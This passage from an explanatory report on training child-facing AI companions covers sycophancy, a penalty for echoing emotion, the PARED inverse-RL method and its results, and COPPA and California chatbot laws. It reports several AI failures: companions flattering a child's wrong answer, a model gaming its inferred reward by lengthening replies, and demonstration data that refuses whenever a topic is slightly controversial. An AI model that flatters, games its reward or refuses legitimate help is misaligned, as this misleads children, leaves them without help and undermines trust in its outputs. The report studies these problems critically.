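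The paper includes no experiment showing that raters choose this way. It also overstates earlier findings by claiming that human raters consistently value agreeableness over accuracy. The people in Sharma's data favoured truthful replies as well, and the preference for agreement varied widely between the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared. Its argument about timing is stronger, and applies to anyone who judges a reply on the spot, including a specialist.

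Jiao and colleagues propose two changes to training. The first is to have an AI judge choose between replies using written principles, such as separating feelings from facts and encouraging young people to solve problems themselves. The second is a penalty for echoing the user's emotions:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Here similarity measures how closely the reply's emotional tone matches the user's, with 1 as a perfect match. Even a perfect match loses only 0.07 points. If raters prefer the sympathetic reply by 56 to 44, it leads by 0.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so on that scale the penalty would have to be more than three times as strong for the other reply to score higher.

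The penalty also targets only one form of sycophancy. If a child flatly states that 7 + 5 is 13 and the companion replies "Brilliant!", the reply would probably not be penalized, because it doesn't match her tone. A companion might be penalized, however, for sharing her delight at a birthday present.

One objection is that an unsympathetic companion will drive a troubled child away before it can help. Jiao and colleagues reply that constant comfort prevents her from learning to cope. But a companion can acknowledge that she is hurt without agreeing that everyone hates her. The practitioners in Cha's study liked replies that acknowledged a child's pain, and participants in Yu's study distinguished helpful affirmation from excessive affirmation. Their judgements support limiting validation but don't support making the companion emotionally neutral.

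### Learning from examples of good conduct

Specialists could also write example replies instead of rating the companion's own. Developers could then train the companion to imitate those examples. They could also use inverse reinforcement learning, which Chu and colleagues used to audit chatbots, to derive a reward from the examples and use it to improve the companion's own replies.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe a method of this kind called PARED. It works in five steps:

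1. The researchers collected 4,000 demonstration replies, half written for adults and half for children.
2. The language model in training answered the same prompts.
3. Software reduced every reply to eight numbers: its helpfulness, its harmlessness, its length and its mix of five topics.
4. A simple classifier used these numbers to estimate the probability D that a reply was a demonstration.
5. Training pushed the model towards replies with a higher reward, log D, and the researchers kept refitting the classifier as the replies changed.

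A reply that the classifier rates as 80% likely to be a demonstration gets a reward of −0.22, and one rated 20% likely gets −1.61. The child and adult settings have separate classifiers, so harmlessness, for example, can count for more with children. Both classifiers train the same model, and a line in the model's instructions specifies whether its audience is children or adults.

The advantage for a companion is that the child's reactions don't affect the reward, so making her easier to please or asking for a rating in a warm voice doesn't increase it.

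Wiliński and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. A second language model compared the trained and original versions' replies to 400 new prompts per audience. The table shows how often the trained version won, excluding ties.

| Training | Child setting | Adult setting |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.8% | 71.9% |
| PARED only | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 91.5% | 80.1% |

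PARED therefore worked best as an addition to imitation. Results were weaker with a second model, Gemma 3, where imitation followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons across both audiences, while imitation followed by simply rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9%.

The model could also exploit the inferred reward by writing longer replies. When the researchers stopped refitting the classifier, the model's average reply grew from 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480. With refitting, the average ended at 648. Because the reward uses only eight named features, the researchers could trace the problem to length. A companion with this fault would write the long replies that Cha's practitioners said children don't read.

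A bigger problem is that no human wrote the demonstrations, despite the paper's title. They came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it to imagine a user aged about 9 to 13, to refuse when in doubt, and to refuse and recommend a trusted adult whenever a topic was even slightly controversial. The model that judged the results also had instructions to prefer cautious replies for children.

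The 91.5% therefore shows that Qwen learned a cautious style, but it doesn't measure whether the style is good for children. The practitioners in Cha's study thought refusals could harm a child who needed help. The reward can't easily detect this harm, because the harmlessness scorer is instructed to give a bare "I can't help with that" 9 or 10 out of 10 when the request is dangerous. The helpfulness scorer gives any refusal 1 or 2, even if it tells the child whom to ask.

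Better demonstrations could fix much of this, and it may not take many. With only 500 demonstrations, 250 of them for children, imitation followed by PARED won 72.8% of comparisons in the child setting. Nineteen practitioners could write 250 replies by writing about 13 each. The designer could also add a feature for whether a reply gives the child someone to turn to. Nobody has yet tested PARED with human demonstrations. People writing replies in advance also still can't know that a particular child is bored or frightened.

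### Keeping children's data out of training

A company that never trains on children's data doesn't need to estimate their biases, and its system can't learn which tactics win their approval. The company also avoids storing their private conversations for training. US privacy law restricts these practices but doesn't ban them entirely.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), usually called the COPPA Rule, applies to companies whose online services are directed to children under 13, or who know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These companies must get verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose that information. The latest amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

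The amendments allow companies to train AI on children's data if parents consent. The Commission does not regard giving children's information to third parties for AI training as "integral" to a service, according to the commentary quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). The law firm Venable (2025) explains that a company needs separate parental consent for disclosures that aren't integral. A toy maker that sends children's chats to another company for training would therefore have to ask parents specifically. If it trains its own model, it doesn't need this separate consent, but it still needs the ordinary consent to collect and use the data.

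The amended rule also bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and counts voiceprints and facial templates as personal information, according to Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025). In a 2023 case, the Commission had already alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete some data when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The Commission said the recordings had been valuable for training Alexa to understand children, so the case concerned speech recognition, not training on children's approval.

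The rule covers only personal information, so an anonymous rating can fall outside it. Personal information includes names, recordings of a child's voice, identifiers that can be used to recognise a user over time, and other information that a company links to any of these. A company that stores only "story 12, four stars", with nothing that points to a child, holds no personal information, but it would if it attached the rating to the child's account or kept a recording of the child saying "good robot".

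Privacy law therefore applies most clearly to a toy that remembers one child and adapts to her, and least to a pool of anonymous ratings, even though a bias that most children share would spread from that pool to every toy. The COPPA Rule also leaves out teenagers, who use many companion apps.

California regulates the products themselves. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date of SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives 1 July 2027, when companies must begin sending annual reports to the state. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several more bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.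 One of them, SB 1119, requires companies either to check every user's age or to give every user the protections meant for minors, Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law*. Another, SB 867, bans toys that contain companion chatbots. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), gives no starting date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| California law | Main requirement | Dates |
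|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Tell users who might be misled that they are talking to a machine, remind minors every three hours, and have a procedure for talk of self-harm | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 867 | Don't make or sell toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 |
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone | Signed 10 September 2026 |

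The toy ban applies to any toy with a chatbot that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time, whether or not the toy learns from children. Companion apps on phones aren't toys and remain legal. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the ban, argues in a California Senate press release that the ban gives the state time to set safety standards. Trade and business groups, including the California Retailers Association, opposed it.

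Newsom rejected a broader chatbot bill in 2025. According to Newsday, he objected that its restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using such products at all. A ban on training would avoid that problem, because children could still talk to a companion that didn't learn from them.

It would have other drawbacks. A toy that has never learned from children's voices will probably mishear children more often, and many of the complaints about Curio's toys were about failures to respond properly. Lawmakers could address this by letting companies use recordings to improve speech recognition with a parent's consent, while barring them from using the child's praise, talking time or return visits as a reward.

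Companies could also keep asking children what they think. If a girl says that a story frightened her, an employee can read the complaint and fix the story without any model learning to win her approval. But a company that tests two versions every month and keeps the one that children rate higher is still training on their approval, only more slowly, so an effective ban would have to cover such tests too.
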